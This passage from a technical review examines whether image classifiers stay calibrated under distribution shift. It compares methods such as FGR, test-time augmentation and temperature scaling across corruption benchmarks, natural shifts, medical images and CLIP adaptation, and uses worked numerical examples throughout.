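Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, change the training instead of the calibrator. They argue that shifts mostly alter fine detail, such as texture and noise, and that networks become overconfident by relying on it. Their method, FGR, removes fine detail from about 5% of the training images in each pass through the data. It splits each of these images into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, converts the blocks into frequencies and rounds these coarsely. JPEG compression, one of the 15 test corruptions, does the same.

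Training on such pictures tends to make the network underconfident on ordinary ones. To prevent this, FGR computes two gradients at each step, where a gradient is the direction in which a loss rises fastest. One, *g*<sub>main</sub>, comes from the classification loss on all the pictures. The other, *g*<sub>cal</sub>, comes from a smooth version of ECE on the unfiltered pictures. If the two conflict, meaning that their dot product is negative, FGR removes the conflicting part:

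$$g = g_{\text{main}} - \frac{g_{\text{main}} \cdot g_{\text{cal}}}{\lVert g_{\text{cal}} \rVert^2}\; g_{\text{cal}}$$

In a model with two weights, if *g*<sub>main</sub> = (1, −2) and *g*<sub>cal</sub> = (0, 1), the dot product is −2 and the corrected gradient is (1, 0). A small enough step still reduces the classification loss and doesn't increase the calibration loss. If the gradients don't conflict, FGR uses *g*<sub>main</sub> unchanged.

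FGR's classification loss, dual focal loss, is itself a calibration method, so the fairest comparison is with a network trained on that loss alone. The table gives ECE in per cent after temperature scaling in every case, from an August 2025 version of the paper.

| Test images | Cross-entropy | Dual focal loss | FGR | Gain of FGR over dual focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 15.20 | 13.84 | 7.07 | 6.77 |
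| CIFAR-100-C | 14.11 | 12.61 | 10.45 | 2.16 |
| TinyImageNet-C | 14.25 | 16.71 | 12.96 | 3.75 |
| Camelyon17 | 6.18 | 2.12 | 1.82 | 0.30 |
| iWildCam | 3.61 | 3.57 | 2.97 | 0.60 |
| FMoW | 5.70 | 4.30 | 3.84 | 0.46 |

FGR improves calibration on all six test sets, but by much less on natural shifts (at most 0.6 points) than on corruptions (2.2 to 6.8 points). This is partly because temperature scaling leaves less error to remove on the natural sets. FGR cuts the ECE left after temperature scaling by 11 to 17% on natural shifts and by 17 to 49% on corruptions.

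The comparison between FGR and dual focal loss is less controlled on the corruption suites than on WILDS. On the suites, FGR retrained only the last layer of a network already trained with cross-entropy, while dual focal loss trained a network from scratch. On WILDS, both methods fine-tuned the whole network.

FGR leads the best of the other losses by more than four points on CIFAR-10-C, but this lead nearly disappears on natural images. After temperature scaling, the lowest ECE among cross-entropy and the five other losses is 2.12% on Camelyon17, 3.08% on iWildCam and 3.60% on FMoW. FGR is slightly better on the first two datasets and slightly worse on the third.

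Temperature scaling still matters more than the training method on FMoW. FGR without temperature scaling has an ECE of 25%, compared with 5.7% for an ordinary network with it. On CIFAR-10-C, FGR alone has the lower ECE, at 7.1% compared with 15.2% for an ordinary network with temperature scaling.

Even the gain on corruptions depends on how the network is trained. When Zhang and colleagues varied the batch size (the number of images in each training step), FGR's ECE on CIFAR-10-C ranged from 7.8 to 14.8% before temperature scaling. At their recommended batch size of 128, it was 12.2%, slightly worse than the best rival loss at 11.2%. They also report 6.8% for a network trained from scratch with the same nominal batch size. They acknowledge that FGR gains less on Office-Home than on corruptions.

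### Averaging over altered copies of a skin image

*Test Time Augmentation Meets Post-hoc Calibration* (Hekler, Brinker and Buettner, 2023) adds a step before the calibrator. The method makes four altered copies of each test image, with small random changes in rotation, zoom, brightness and perspective, and averages the logits of all five images. It then applies a calibrator fitted in the usual way on unaltered images.

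On corrupted CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this improved ECE for every calibrator they tried. For a natural test, they trained networks to distinguish melanoma from harmless moles in images from Barcelona, Vienna and Queensland, then tested the networks on 830 images from New York and 295 from Sydney. The Brier score and negative log-likelihood improved at both sites, but both scores also reward accuracy, and they don't report ECE for these sites.

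On the in-distribution skin images with temperature scaling, the extra step raised accuracy from 85.1 to 86.9% and improved the Brier score, but ECE rose from 2.7 to 3.3%. ECE also rose with the other three calibrators, although all these changes are small compared with the variation between architectures.

Hekler and colleagues list how many of one network's predictions on the New York images exceed each of nine confidence thresholds. The mean confidence estimated from these counts is about 0.94 without recalibration, 0.83 with temperature scaling and 0.82 with the extra step. Among predictions with confidence above 0.55, the extra step raised accuracy from 71.5% to 73.7%. Temperature scaling therefore reduced overconfidence by about 11 points, and the extra step seems to have reduced it by another two or three, mostly by making the network more accurate.

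### Who measured the gains

The table compares reductions in ECE, in percentage points. The baseline is ordinary temperature scaling for every method except FGR, which is compared with dual focal loss plus temperature scaling. Negative numbers mean that the method made calibration worse.

| Method | Corruptions | Natural shifts | Who ran the natural test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling on noisy images | 6.4 on CIFAR-10, 1.3 on ImageNet | Some gain on ObjectNet | Its developers |
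| STS | Gain at high severity | 0.0 to 0.2 on ImageNetV2 and sketches, 1.4 on Office-Home, 9.0 on VisDA-2017 | Its developers |
| SAC | Gain at high severity | 0.0 to 0.4 on ImageNetV2, 5.4 on sketches, −0.4 on Office-Home, 5.8 on VisDA-2017 | Its developers |
| FGR | 2.2 to 6.8 | 0.3 to 0.6 | Its developers |
| Averaging over altered copies | Gain on every corruption type | ECE not reported | Its developers |
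| EBS | Gain | Gain, but none once temperature scaling also has textures | Independent group |
| DAC | Gain | Gain, little change or loss, depending on the dataset | Independent group |

Developers ran five of the seven tests on natural data. In the two independent tests, EBS had no clear advantage of its own, and DAC improved calibration on some datasets but not on others. Two independent results are too few to prove that developers' tests are too favourable, but EBS shows how a test can be too favourable even when its measurements are correct. Developers choose the baselines, and a baseline that lacks the new method's extra data makes the method look better than it is. SAC has a similar advantage over temperature scaling because it uses unlabelled images from the new source.

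Tests run by a method's competitors can also be unfair to it. CPCS and TransCal were both designed to adapt to a new source of images, but they did very badly on sketches in a study that promoted STS and SAC. In the same study, TransCal had the lowest average ECE on Office-Home, ahead of both STS and SAC.

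## Network architecture, model generation and the direction of the error

Ensembling and recalibration both start from a trained network, which may already tend towards overconfidence or underconfidence. In 2021, the newest networks seemed to be among the best calibrated under shift. By 2025, several leading networks were underconfident on ordinary images, so a moderate shift could lower their ECE. This effect occurs on both ImageNet-C and natural photographs, but it depends on how the network was trained, and retraining the same architecture for another task can remove it.

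Convolutional networks, such as ResNet and ConvNeXt, apply the same small filters across the whole image. Transformers, such as the Vision Transformer (ViT), Swin, BEiT and EVA, split the image into patches and combine information between patches using weights that depend on the image.

### Do the best-calibrated families stay the best?

In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues measured 180 networks from 16 families. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the newer families were more accurate and better calibrated than older networks. Two of the best were ViT, a transformer that works on image patches, and MLP-Mixer, which also works on patches but uses neither convolutions nor attention.

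On ImageNet-C, error and ECE generally rose with corruption severity, but ECE rose more slowly for ViT and MLP-Mixer than for the other families, with or without temperature scaling. Larger networks were slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on ordinary images, but in most families they were better calibrated on heavily corrupted images, especially after temperature scaling.

On the natural test sets (ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A), the families largely kept the order they had on ordinary images. The networks that were Pareto-optimal on ImageNet, meaning that no other network was both more accurate and better calibrated, stayed Pareto-optimal on the natural sets. Minderer and colleagues concluded that good calibration on ordinary images can reasonably be expected to extend to unforeseen shifts.

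ViT and MLP-Mixer did well on both kinds of shift, which is some evidence that a corruption suite can identify good model families. This evidence is weak because the study compares each shifted set with ordinary ImageNet and gives no rank correlation between ImageNet-C and the natural sets. Accuracy and calibration were also strongly correlated on the natural sets, so part of the agreement comes from accuracy. The researchers adjusted the Brier score and negative log-likelihood for classification error and found that the families kept similar positions, but didn't show the same adjustment for ECE.

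They also used 100 bins, which leaves 75 images per bin on ImageNet-A and 400 on ImageNet, so chance can inflate the ECEs more on ImageNet-A.

### A set of networks that did not keep its order

*An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (Pinto, Torr and Dokania, 2022) tested 13 networks on four natural shifts. The networks included ConvNeXt and Swin, which were missing from the main 2021 comparison, and BiT, a family of large ResNets. The table gives ECE in per cent, without temperature scaling, for eight of the 13.

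| Network | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-R50x1 (smallest) | 3.5 | 8.5 | 15.5 | 42.9 | 24.9 |
| BiT-R152x4 (largest) | 9.4 | 15.8 | 15.3 | 29.9 | 31.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 8.3 | 8.9 |
| ConvNeXt-XL | 2.4 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 11.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 5.2 | 22.9 | 13.0 |
| ViT-L/16 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 3.1 | 12.0 | 10.7 |
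| Swin-B | 8.4 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 8.8 | 7.8 |
| Swin-L | 5.5 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 6.2 | 8.7 |

The two ViTs are the best calibrated of all 13 on ordinary images, but Swin-L and all the ConvNeXts have a lower ECE than either of them on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. Pinto and colleagues found no type of architecture that was best calibrated everywhere. Their published figures also allow a direct check of how well ECE on ordinary images predicts the order under shift. These are the rank correlations:

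| Networks | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| The seven that are not BiT | −0.32 | −0.96 | −0.54 | −0.89 |

The calibration ranking of the seven ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin networks on ordinary images is nearly reversed on renditions and sketches. Results on the natural shifts correlate much better with one another, at 0.73 to 0.91 between any two shifts for all 13 networks and 0.25 to 0.86 for these seven. Seven networks from three families are a small sample, and the researchers ran no corruption test on them. But the near-reversal is consistent with Wenzel and colleagues' finding that ECE on ordinary images poorly predicts ECE under natural shift.

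The advantage of larger models is also less consistent here than on ImageNet-C. ECE falls from the smallest BiT to the largest on ImageNet-A but rises on ImageNetV2 and on sketches. ImageNet-A contains only images that ResNet-50 misclassified, which may explain the fall, since the smallest BiT is a variant of that network. Pinto and colleagues didn't apply temperature scaling, and the trend with size on ImageNet-C was also weaker without it.

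Swin-B's results are the most unusual in the table. Its accuracy is ten percentage points lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet and 25 points lower on ImageNet-R, yet its ECE is better on both, which would be unlikely if the network were overconfident.

### Why a shift can improve ECE

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, studied this effect on both corrupted and natural images. (Hekler and Buettner also worked on the 2023 method of averaging over altered copies.) They took six trained networks from a public library:

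| Network | Type | Pretraining before ordinary ImageNet | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | None | Older |
| Swin-S3-B | Transformer | None | Older |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | Larger ImageNet collection | Older |
| BEiT-B/16 | Transformer | Larger ImageNet collection, partly by filling in hidden patches | Newer |
| EVA-S/14 | Transformer | Larger ImageNet collection, by filling in hidden patches | Newer |
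| ConvNeXt-B | Convolutional | Larger ImageNet collection | Newer |

On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the newer networks were more accurate but worse calibrated. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, while ViT had 81.8% and 0.038. The newer networks' miscalibration was mostly underconfidence.

The researchers then used 95 corrupted sets, made from 19 types of corruption at five severities. Averaged over the types, ECE rose steadily with severity for the older networks but fell for the newer ones, even though the newer networks' accuracy also fell.

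The older and newer networks differed in the same way on natural photographs. On ImageNetV2, the older networks' ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051, and the newer networks' ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037. On ImageNet-A, the older networks became much worse calibrated, while the newer ones changed little and ConvNeXt improved slightly.

Signed ECE (accuracy minus confidence) explains how both can happen. In this invented example, a shift lowers accuracy by 0.10 and mean confidence by 0.07 in two networks, each of which errs in the same direction in every bin:

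| Network | Images | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Signed ECE | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts underconfident | Ordinary | 0.86 | 0.77 | +0.09 | 0.09 |
| Starts underconfident | Shifted | 0.76 | 0.70 | +0.06 | 0.06 |
| Starts overconfident | Ordinary | 0.82 | 0.86 | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| Starts overconfident | Shifted | 0.72 | 0.79 | −0.07 | 0.07 |

Signed ECE falls by 0.03 in both networks, so both move equally far towards overconfidence. ECE improves in one and worsens in the other only because they start on opposite sides of zero. In general, if a network starts underconfident by *u*, and a shift lowers its accuracy by *g* more than its confidence, then

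$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{shifted}} = |\,u - g\,|$$

The shift improves ECE as long as *g* is less than 2*u*, and ECE is zero when *g* equals *u*. When *g* exceeds *u*, the network is overconfident, and a stronger shift makes its ECE worse, as it does for other networks.

The same arithmetic applies to ImageNetV2. If the older networks were overconfident to begin with, their signed ECE fell by 0.016 to 0.051. The newer networks' fell by at least 0.022 to 0.037, and by more if any of them crossed zero. These ranges overlap, so the newer networks were not clearly more stable on ImageNetV2. The difference was mostly that they started out underconfident, so their signed ECE could fall some way before they became overconfident.

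This is still good evidence that a result can carry over from corruptions to natural shifts. The networks and the measure were the same on both kinds of image, and each group's ECE moved in the same direction on ImageNet-C as on ImageNetV2. A researcher could have correctly predicted from the ImageNet-C results alone which networks would improve on ImageNetV2. All six networks also moved towards overconfidence on both kinds of image.

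ImageNet-A is weaker support because its pictures were chosen for ResNet-50's failure on them, so ResNet-50 was bound to do badly. Hekler and colleagues also don't specify whether they removed the 800 ImageNet classes absent from ImageNet-A, a choice that can change the sign of the error.

### What makes a network underconfident

Minderer and colleagues had already seen the effect in 2021, in the EfficientNet-NoisyStudent family. These networks were underconfident on ordinary images, and their ECE improved as corruption grew. The researchers described such networks as biased towards a high level of shift and worse calibrated when there is little or none, and did not count the improvement as robustness. After temperature scaling, this family's ECE rose with severity, as it did for the other families.

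They suspected that label smoothing caused the underconfidence, because this was the only family in their comparison trained with it. With 1,000 classes and 10% smoothing, the target probability for the correct class is 0.9001 instead of 1. A network that matched its targets exactly would have a confidence of about 0.90 even on pictures it classifies correctly 98% of the time, making it underconfident by 0.08.

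To test this, they trained EfficientNet-B4 with different amounts of smoothing. Before temperature scaling, smoothed networks had the lowest ECE on ImageNet-C, and the best amount of smoothing depended on the corruption severity. After temperature scaling, the network trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every severity. Smoothing had only lowered confidence, much as a higher temperature would.

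The cause is less clear for ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT. Hekler and colleagues list architecture, pretraining data, augmentation and regularisation as possible reasons, but didn't train networks to separate their effects. Pretraining on more images can't be enough by itself, because their ViT was also pretrained on more images and behaved like the older networks.

Architecture alone can't explain the differences in calibration either. Pinto and colleagues measured an ECE of 2.9% for a ConvNeXt-B on ordinary images, about a third of the 9.4% that Hekler and colleagues found for a network also called ConvNeXt-B. The accuracies also differ slightly (85.5% and 86.2%), so the two groups probably used different trained weights or prepared the images differently. The Swin-B of 2022, pretrained on the larger ImageNet collection, improved from 8.4% to 4.9% on ImageNetV2, while the Swin variant of 2025,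 trained only on ordinary ImageNet, was among those that got worse.

Unsigned ECE can hide a change from underconfidence to overconfidence. The ConvNeXt-B of 2022 had an ECE of 2.9% on both ImageNet and ImageNetV2, although its accuracy fell by ten points. Its confidence may have fallen by the same amount, or it may have gone from 2.9 points underconfident to 2.9 points overconfident, in which case a slightly stronger shift would worsen its calibration. Distinguishing these cases requires the signed figures, which Pinto and colleagues don't report.

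### When temperature scaling makes a network worse

When a network starts out underconfident, temperature scaling fitted on ordinary images corrects this by raising its confidence. For ConvNeXt, this reduced ECE on ordinary images from 0.094 to 0.016, but it also removed the underconfidence that had protected the network against overconfidence under shift.

Suppose a network starts underconfident by 0.08, and temperature scaling corrects this exactly without changing *g*, the extra loss of accuracy. Then its ECE depends on the shift as follows:

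| Extra loss of accuracy, *g* | ECE without temperature scaling | ECE with temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

Temperature scaling does harm once *g* exceeds half the starting underconfidence. In practice it changes *g* as well, so the threshold is only approximate.

EVA followed this pattern on ImageNet-C. Temperature scaling raised its ECE by 0.018 at severity 4 and by 0.034 at severity 5, and the three more flexible calibrators that Hekler and colleagues tested also worsened its calibration there. All the calibrators worsened EVA's calibration even on ImageNetV2, a fairly mild shift. ConvNeXt stayed underconfident for longer as the shift grew, so the calibrators helped it on ImageNetV2 and harmed it only on ImageNet-A. They improved the calibration of ResNet-50 and ViT on both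 natural sets, though less on ImageNet-A.

Recalibrating a network on ordinary images can worsen its calibration under natural shifts, as it can under synthetic corruptions, if the network was underconfident to begin with. The severity at which this happens is harder to apply to natural shifts, because ImageNetV2 has no severity number and the threshold differs between EVA and ConvNeXt.

Underconfidence is still no substitute for calibration, because a clinic that mostly sees familiar images would regularly get confidences that are too low. The newer networks also seem to have an advantage besides their starting point, because even after recalibration they had a lower ECE than the older ones on the natural sets. On ordinary images, temperature scaling left ConvNeXt and ViT with similar small errors (0.016 and 0.021), so ConvNeXt's lower ECE under shift suggests that its *g* was smaller. The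 comparison with Swin is less clear, because temperature scaling removed little of Swin's starting error.

### Retraining for medical images

Hekler and colleagues next tried four of the architectures (ResNet, ConvNeXt, ViT and BEiT) on medical tasks:

| Images | Number | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | 780 | Benign or malignant |
| Close-up photographs of skin | 10,015 | Seven kinds of lesion |
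| Retinal scans | 109,309 | Four diagnoses |
| Chest X-rays of children | 5,586 | Pneumonia or not |

On all four medical datasets, the two convolutional networks were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers. On ImageNet, by contrast, the older ViT had a much lower ECE than ConvNeXt. Among calibration methods, isotonic regression and a method based on smooth curves did best on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but temperature scaling and a close variant were the most reliable on medical images.

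These results do not show that ImageNet findings fail under natural shift, because the medical datasets change the task. The researchers replaced each network's last layer and retrained the whole network on medical images, so they tested different weights on different classes. There was also no distribution shift, since each network's test images came from the same source as its new training images. The comparison shows that an architecture's calibration on one task does not reliably predict its calibration on another, but it does not test whether corruptions can stand in for natural shifts. The breast ultrasound result is also uncertain, because the test set is only part of 780 images and can reveal only large errors.

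Hekler and colleagues did test shift in one of the medical experiments, applying 15 corruptions to the skin images, including black corners and printed characters like those in clinical pictures. ECE rose along with classification error for every architecture, including ConvNeXt and BEiT, which had improved on ImageNet-C.

Both tests are synthetic, so the difference between synthetic and natural images can't explain why they disagree. The researchers suggest that the earlier stability came from extensive pretraining on similar pictures. A simpler possibility is that the retrained networks no longer started out underconfident. Either way, a hospital can't apply an architecture's ImageNet-C result to a network it has retrained. It would have to check the sign of its own network's error on ordinary images, then test that network on corrupted versions of its own images.

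Even on the skin images, the best model depends on the measure used. BEiT's calibration worsened least under corruption, but ConvNeXt still had the lowest ECE. Hekler and colleagues recommend ConvNeXt for deployment, but one set of ImageNet weights and one corrupted medical dataset are not enough evidence for that recommendation.

With satellite images too, pretraining matters more than results on clean images suggest. *Beyond Accuracy* compared networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images with networks pretrained on ordinary photographs. The researchers froze each network and trained only a simple final layer. On two datasets where every network received the same colour channels, the two groups were equally well calibrated on clean images, with ECEs of 0.023 and 0.024. Under simulated cloud at severity 3, the satellite-pretrained networks had an ECE of 0.44 and the others 0.25. Pretraining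 on satellite images therefore gave no protection, and the networks that had it became more overconfident than the others. The study includes no natural shift, so it is unknown whether real cloud would produce the same gap.

### Street scenes from India and in bad weather

de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, asked whether newer networks are better calibrated when the shift is natural and the task is harder. In semantic segmentation, the network labels every pixel of a picture, for example as road, car or pedestrian. They used networks trained on daytime street scenes from 50 European cities in good weather. They tested them on scenes from Hyderabad, Bangalore and the surrounding areas, and on scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness.

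The newer networks, which included ConvNeXt and several transformers, were more accurate than ResNets under these shifts. From the European scenes to the bad-weather ones, segmentation error roughly doubled for the newer networks and tripled for the ResNets, but ECE rose by a factor of about 40 for both groups. That increase may be less severe than it sounds, because the researchers measured it relative to the best ECE on European scenes. If that was 0.005, a fortyfold increase would bring it to 0.20.

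Temperature scaling fitted on European scenes improved every network's calibration somewhat, but a large error remained under shift, and the newer networks were still not clearly better calibrated than the ResNets. A method that predicts a separate temperature for each pixel did better, especially in bad weather, although it was also fitted only on European scenes.

de Jorge and colleagues note that this contradicts the view of 2021, when accuracy and calibration under shift seemed to improve together. The networks, the training data and the task all differ between the two studies, so the contradiction can't be blamed on corrupted images, and the 2021 study had natural test sets of its own. It is a reason to doubt that progress in accuracy will take care of calibration. Roschewitz and colleagues did find better calibration under natural shift in whole-image classifiers built on large pretrained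 models, so the answer may depend on the task.

### Networks that match pictures with text

CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with a short phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and choosing the closest. It can do this without training on those classes, which is called zero-shot classification. In 2021, Minderer and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP was well calibrated for its accuracy. Later studies mostly examine versions that users have adapted, and adaptation can make the model overconfident or underconfident.

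In prompt tuning, the user replaces part of the text prompt with numbers learned from a few labelled pictures. Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues found in *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) that this makes CLIP underconfident on the classes used for tuning and overconfident on new ones. Signed ECE over all classes would partly hide these errors because they have opposite signs.

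They also tested MaPLe, a form of prompt tuning, on four natural variants of ImageNet. The table gives ECE in per cent for MaPLe, two existing corrections (ZS-Norm and Penalty) and their own correction, which adds two terms to the training loss.

| Method | ImageNetV2 | Sketches | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaPLe | 3.1 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| MaPLe with ZS-Norm | 3.4 | 4.1 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 5.4 |
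| MaPLe with Penalty | 3.6 | 4.6 | 7.5 | 7.3 | 5.8 |
| MaPLe with the new loss terms | 3.1 | 3.9 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

MaPLe is well calibrated on all four sets without any correction, and both existing corrections make its calibration worse. The new loss terms help mainly on ImageNet-R. On ImageNet-A and sketches, MaPLe's ECE is well below that of all 13 networks that Pinto and colleagues tested, though the two studies may have handled the absent classes differently. Sharifdeen and colleagues label these figures as results for the tuned classes and give a second table for new classes. The tables are no evidence about new classes under shift, because their accuracies are almost identical (for MaPLe on ImageNet-A, 68.31% in both), which is very unlikely for two separate groups of classes.

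Test-time adaptation, which adjusts CLIP during use on the unlabelled pictures it is classifying, is riskier. In *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) separated the ImageNet-A pictures on which adaptation changed CLIP's answer from those on which it didn't. Accuracy on the second group stays the same, so any change in ECE there comes from confidence alone.

| Adaptation method | Pictures with the same answer | Rise in mean confidence (points) | Rise in ECE (points) |
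|---|---|---|---|
| TPT | 83% | 12.9 | 10.5 |
| TPS | 66% | 29.7 | 20.3 |
| TDA | 90% | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| DPE | 61% | 29.5 | 19.2 |

ECE rose by less than confidence in every row, probably because CLIP started slightly underconfident and the first part of the rise in confidence improved its calibration. If the errors had the same sign in every bin, the starting underconfidence was half the difference between the last two columns, or 0.1 to 5 points. Adaptation then made CLIP substantially overconfident.

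To undo this, Jiang and colleagues use entropy, which measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

Suppose zero-shot CLIP gives three classes probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, for an entropy of 1.03, and adaptation changes them to 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, for an entropy of 0.61. The method raises the temperature for this image until the entropy returns to 1.03, which takes a temperature of about 3.1 and brings confidence back to 0.50. If adaptation has not lowered the entropy, the method does not change the probabilities. It needs no labels and never changes the predicted class. On the four ImageNet variants, it gave a lower average ECE than the other corrections tested for each adaptation method.

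Neither of these studies tests CLIP on corrupted images, so they can't show whether a corruption suite would have revealed the same errors. Test-time adaptation also complicates the use of any such suite, because the adapted network depends on the images it has just received. Adapting it on blurred photographs and adapting it on sketches produce two different classifiers, which may not be similarly calibrated.

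## Whether parametric corruptions represent deployment shift, premise by premise

The argument for using a corruption suite as a stand-in for deployment depends on four premises:

- Deployment does roughly the same things to images as the corruption formulas.
- Nothing changes except the images. Each class stays as common as before, and the labels keep their meaning.
- An average over corruption types and five severities gives a meaningful total.
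- The network has not already met the corruptions, or anything like them, in training.

If all four premises hold, a method that is well calibrated on ImageNet-C should also be well calibrated in deployment. Each premise is true of some deployments but not in general.

### Do the formulas do what deployment does?

Most ImageNet-C formulas treat the whole picture alike, and real optics and weather don't. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, point out that a moving camera blurs near objects more than distant ones, and that fog thickens with distance. They use the standard optical model of fog, in which the colour *I* at a point depends on its clean colour *R*, the colour *A* of the fog and the distance *d*:

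$$I = R\,e^{-\beta d} + A\,(1 - e^{-\beta d})$$

In fog with a *β* of 0.05 per metre, a dog 10 metres away keeps 61% of its own colour, while a house 60 metres away keeps 5%. The dog remains easy to recognise, but the house nearly disappears. ImageNet-C's fog corruption mixes in a cloud texture that ignores distance, so the dog and the house fade by similar amounts.

A more basic problem for calibration is that corruptions can destroy evidence. A formula works from the clean picture alone and adds no information about the label, so even an ideal classifier can't do better on the corrupted copy than on the original. Under heavy noise, lower confidence is therefore the right response. An unfamiliar viewpoint is different. A person can still see that an upside-down chair is a chair, so the evidence remains and the network misreads it. In this invented example, the network is equally accurate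 in both cases:

| Test images | Best possible accuracy | Network's accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy noise | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Unfamiliar viewpoint | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.28 |

A method that lowers confidence when detail is missing would help with noise but do little for a change in viewpoint, which removes no detail. SAC, which picks a temperature based on how far confidence has fallen, had this weakness on some Office-Home pairs.

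The contrast between noise and viewpoint is less sharp for other distortions, because networks also fail to use evidence that those distortions leave in the image. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduced six highly artificial distortions, such as covering a photograph with stickers or rebuilding it as a mosaic of smaller pictures. A large transformer classified 24.6% of the stickered images and 45.2% of the mosaics correctly. After fine-tuning on more than 336,000 distorted images, it classified 67.4% and 80.6% correctly. So at least 43 points of its original 75% error on stickers came from failing to use evidence that was still in the images. The study didn't run the same check on Gaussian noise, where the share could be much smaller.

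The strongest argument that these corruptions are realistic is that real images contain blur, noise and compression. Li and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a large collection of web images, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found similar images. A hospital whose new scanner produces noisier images has good reason to test on noise. But noise is rarely the only change. In the Indian retinal photographs that Band and colleagues used, the patients and cameras also differed.

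### Is the image the only thing that changes?

Suppose a disease goes from 20% of cases to 50%, while the images of sick patients and of healthy patients each look the same as before. A classifier that was calibrated at the old rate will now give almost every patient the wrong probability of disease. No corruption suite can represent this shift, because a suite keeps the labels of the original test set and therefore its disease rate.

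If *p* is the old probability of disease and *p′* the correct new one, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{0.5/0.5}{0.2/0.8} = 4 \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

An output of 0.5 means odds of 1 to 1. The new odds are 4 to 1, so the probability should be 0.8.

| Classifier's probability of disease | Correct new probability | Answer | Stated confidence | Chance that the answer is right |
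|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.31 | Healthy | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 0.30 | 0.63 | Healthy | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | Either | 0.50 | 0.80 if sick, 0.20 if healthy |
| 0.80 | 0.94 | Sick | 0.80 | 0.94 |

The classifier is now overconfident when it calls a patient healthy and underconfident when it calls one sick. For an output of 0.30, the predicted label should also change from healthy to sick.

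Temperature scaling can't repair this, because the correction has to add log 4, or about 1.39, to every patient's log-odds. With two classes, temperature scaling only divides the log-odds by a constant, so an output of 0.5, which has log-odds of 0, stays at 0.5 whatever the temperature. A recalibration method could do perfectly on corrupted images and still lack the adjustment this clinic needs.

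Researchers can add label shift to a corruption test by resampling the classes. With 1,000 labelled images, 200 of them from sick patients, they could keep those 200, draw 200 of the healthy ones at random, and corrupt all 400. This discards 600 images, and they have to guess how common the disease will be in deployment. It also leaves out changes within a class, such as milder cases of the disease, and changes in how doctors grade it.

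### What does an average over severities tell a user?

Calibration under corruption is usually scored as an unweighted mean. For example, *What Are Effective Labels for Augmented Data?*, a 2023 paper on AutoLabel, averages ECE over all corruption types (17 for CIFAR and 15 for ImageNet) and all five severities. This gives severity 5 the same weight as severity 1, though no survey of real cameras or clinics supports weighting them equally.

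The weights can decide which network looks better. *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020) gives ECE at each severity of ImageNet-C for two networks trained with the ordinary loss:

| Network | Clean | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean of 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.039 | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.047 | 0.072 | 0.098 | 0.056 |
| ResNet-200 | 0.045 | 0.048 | 0.036 | 0.040 | 0.042 | 0.052 | 0.044 |

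ResNet-200 has the better mean, but only because of severities 3 to 5. If half of a user's images resemble severity 1, 30% severity 2, 15% severity 3 and 5% severity 4, the weighted averages are 0.037 for ResNet-50 and 0.043 for ResNet-200. That user should prefer ResNet-50, despite its worse published score.

The mean also counts similar corruptions more than once. ImageNet-C has three kinds of noise, which make up a fifth of the mean, and a network that resists one usually resists the others.

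Mixing corruptions can also hide problems. A classifier might give 100 pictures a confidence of 0.7 and be right on 90% of one half and 50% of the other. Its ECE is zero, although its confidence is too low for the first half and too high for the second. This hidden variation is called grouping loss. *Beyond calibration* (2022) estimated a lower bound on it for many networks at severity 5, once with snow on every image and once with one of 19 corruptions chosen at random for each image. The estimate was higher for snow alone, which is the condition a user in a snowy place would encounter.

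Rankings by accuracy can change with severity even when the images look more realistic. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to turn ImageNet-like pictures gradually into paintings, cartoons or snow scenes. As the painting style grew stronger, an ordinary Vision Transformer went from losing the least accuracy among the compared architectures to doing worse than others. The order stayed the same at every strength of the cartoon style.

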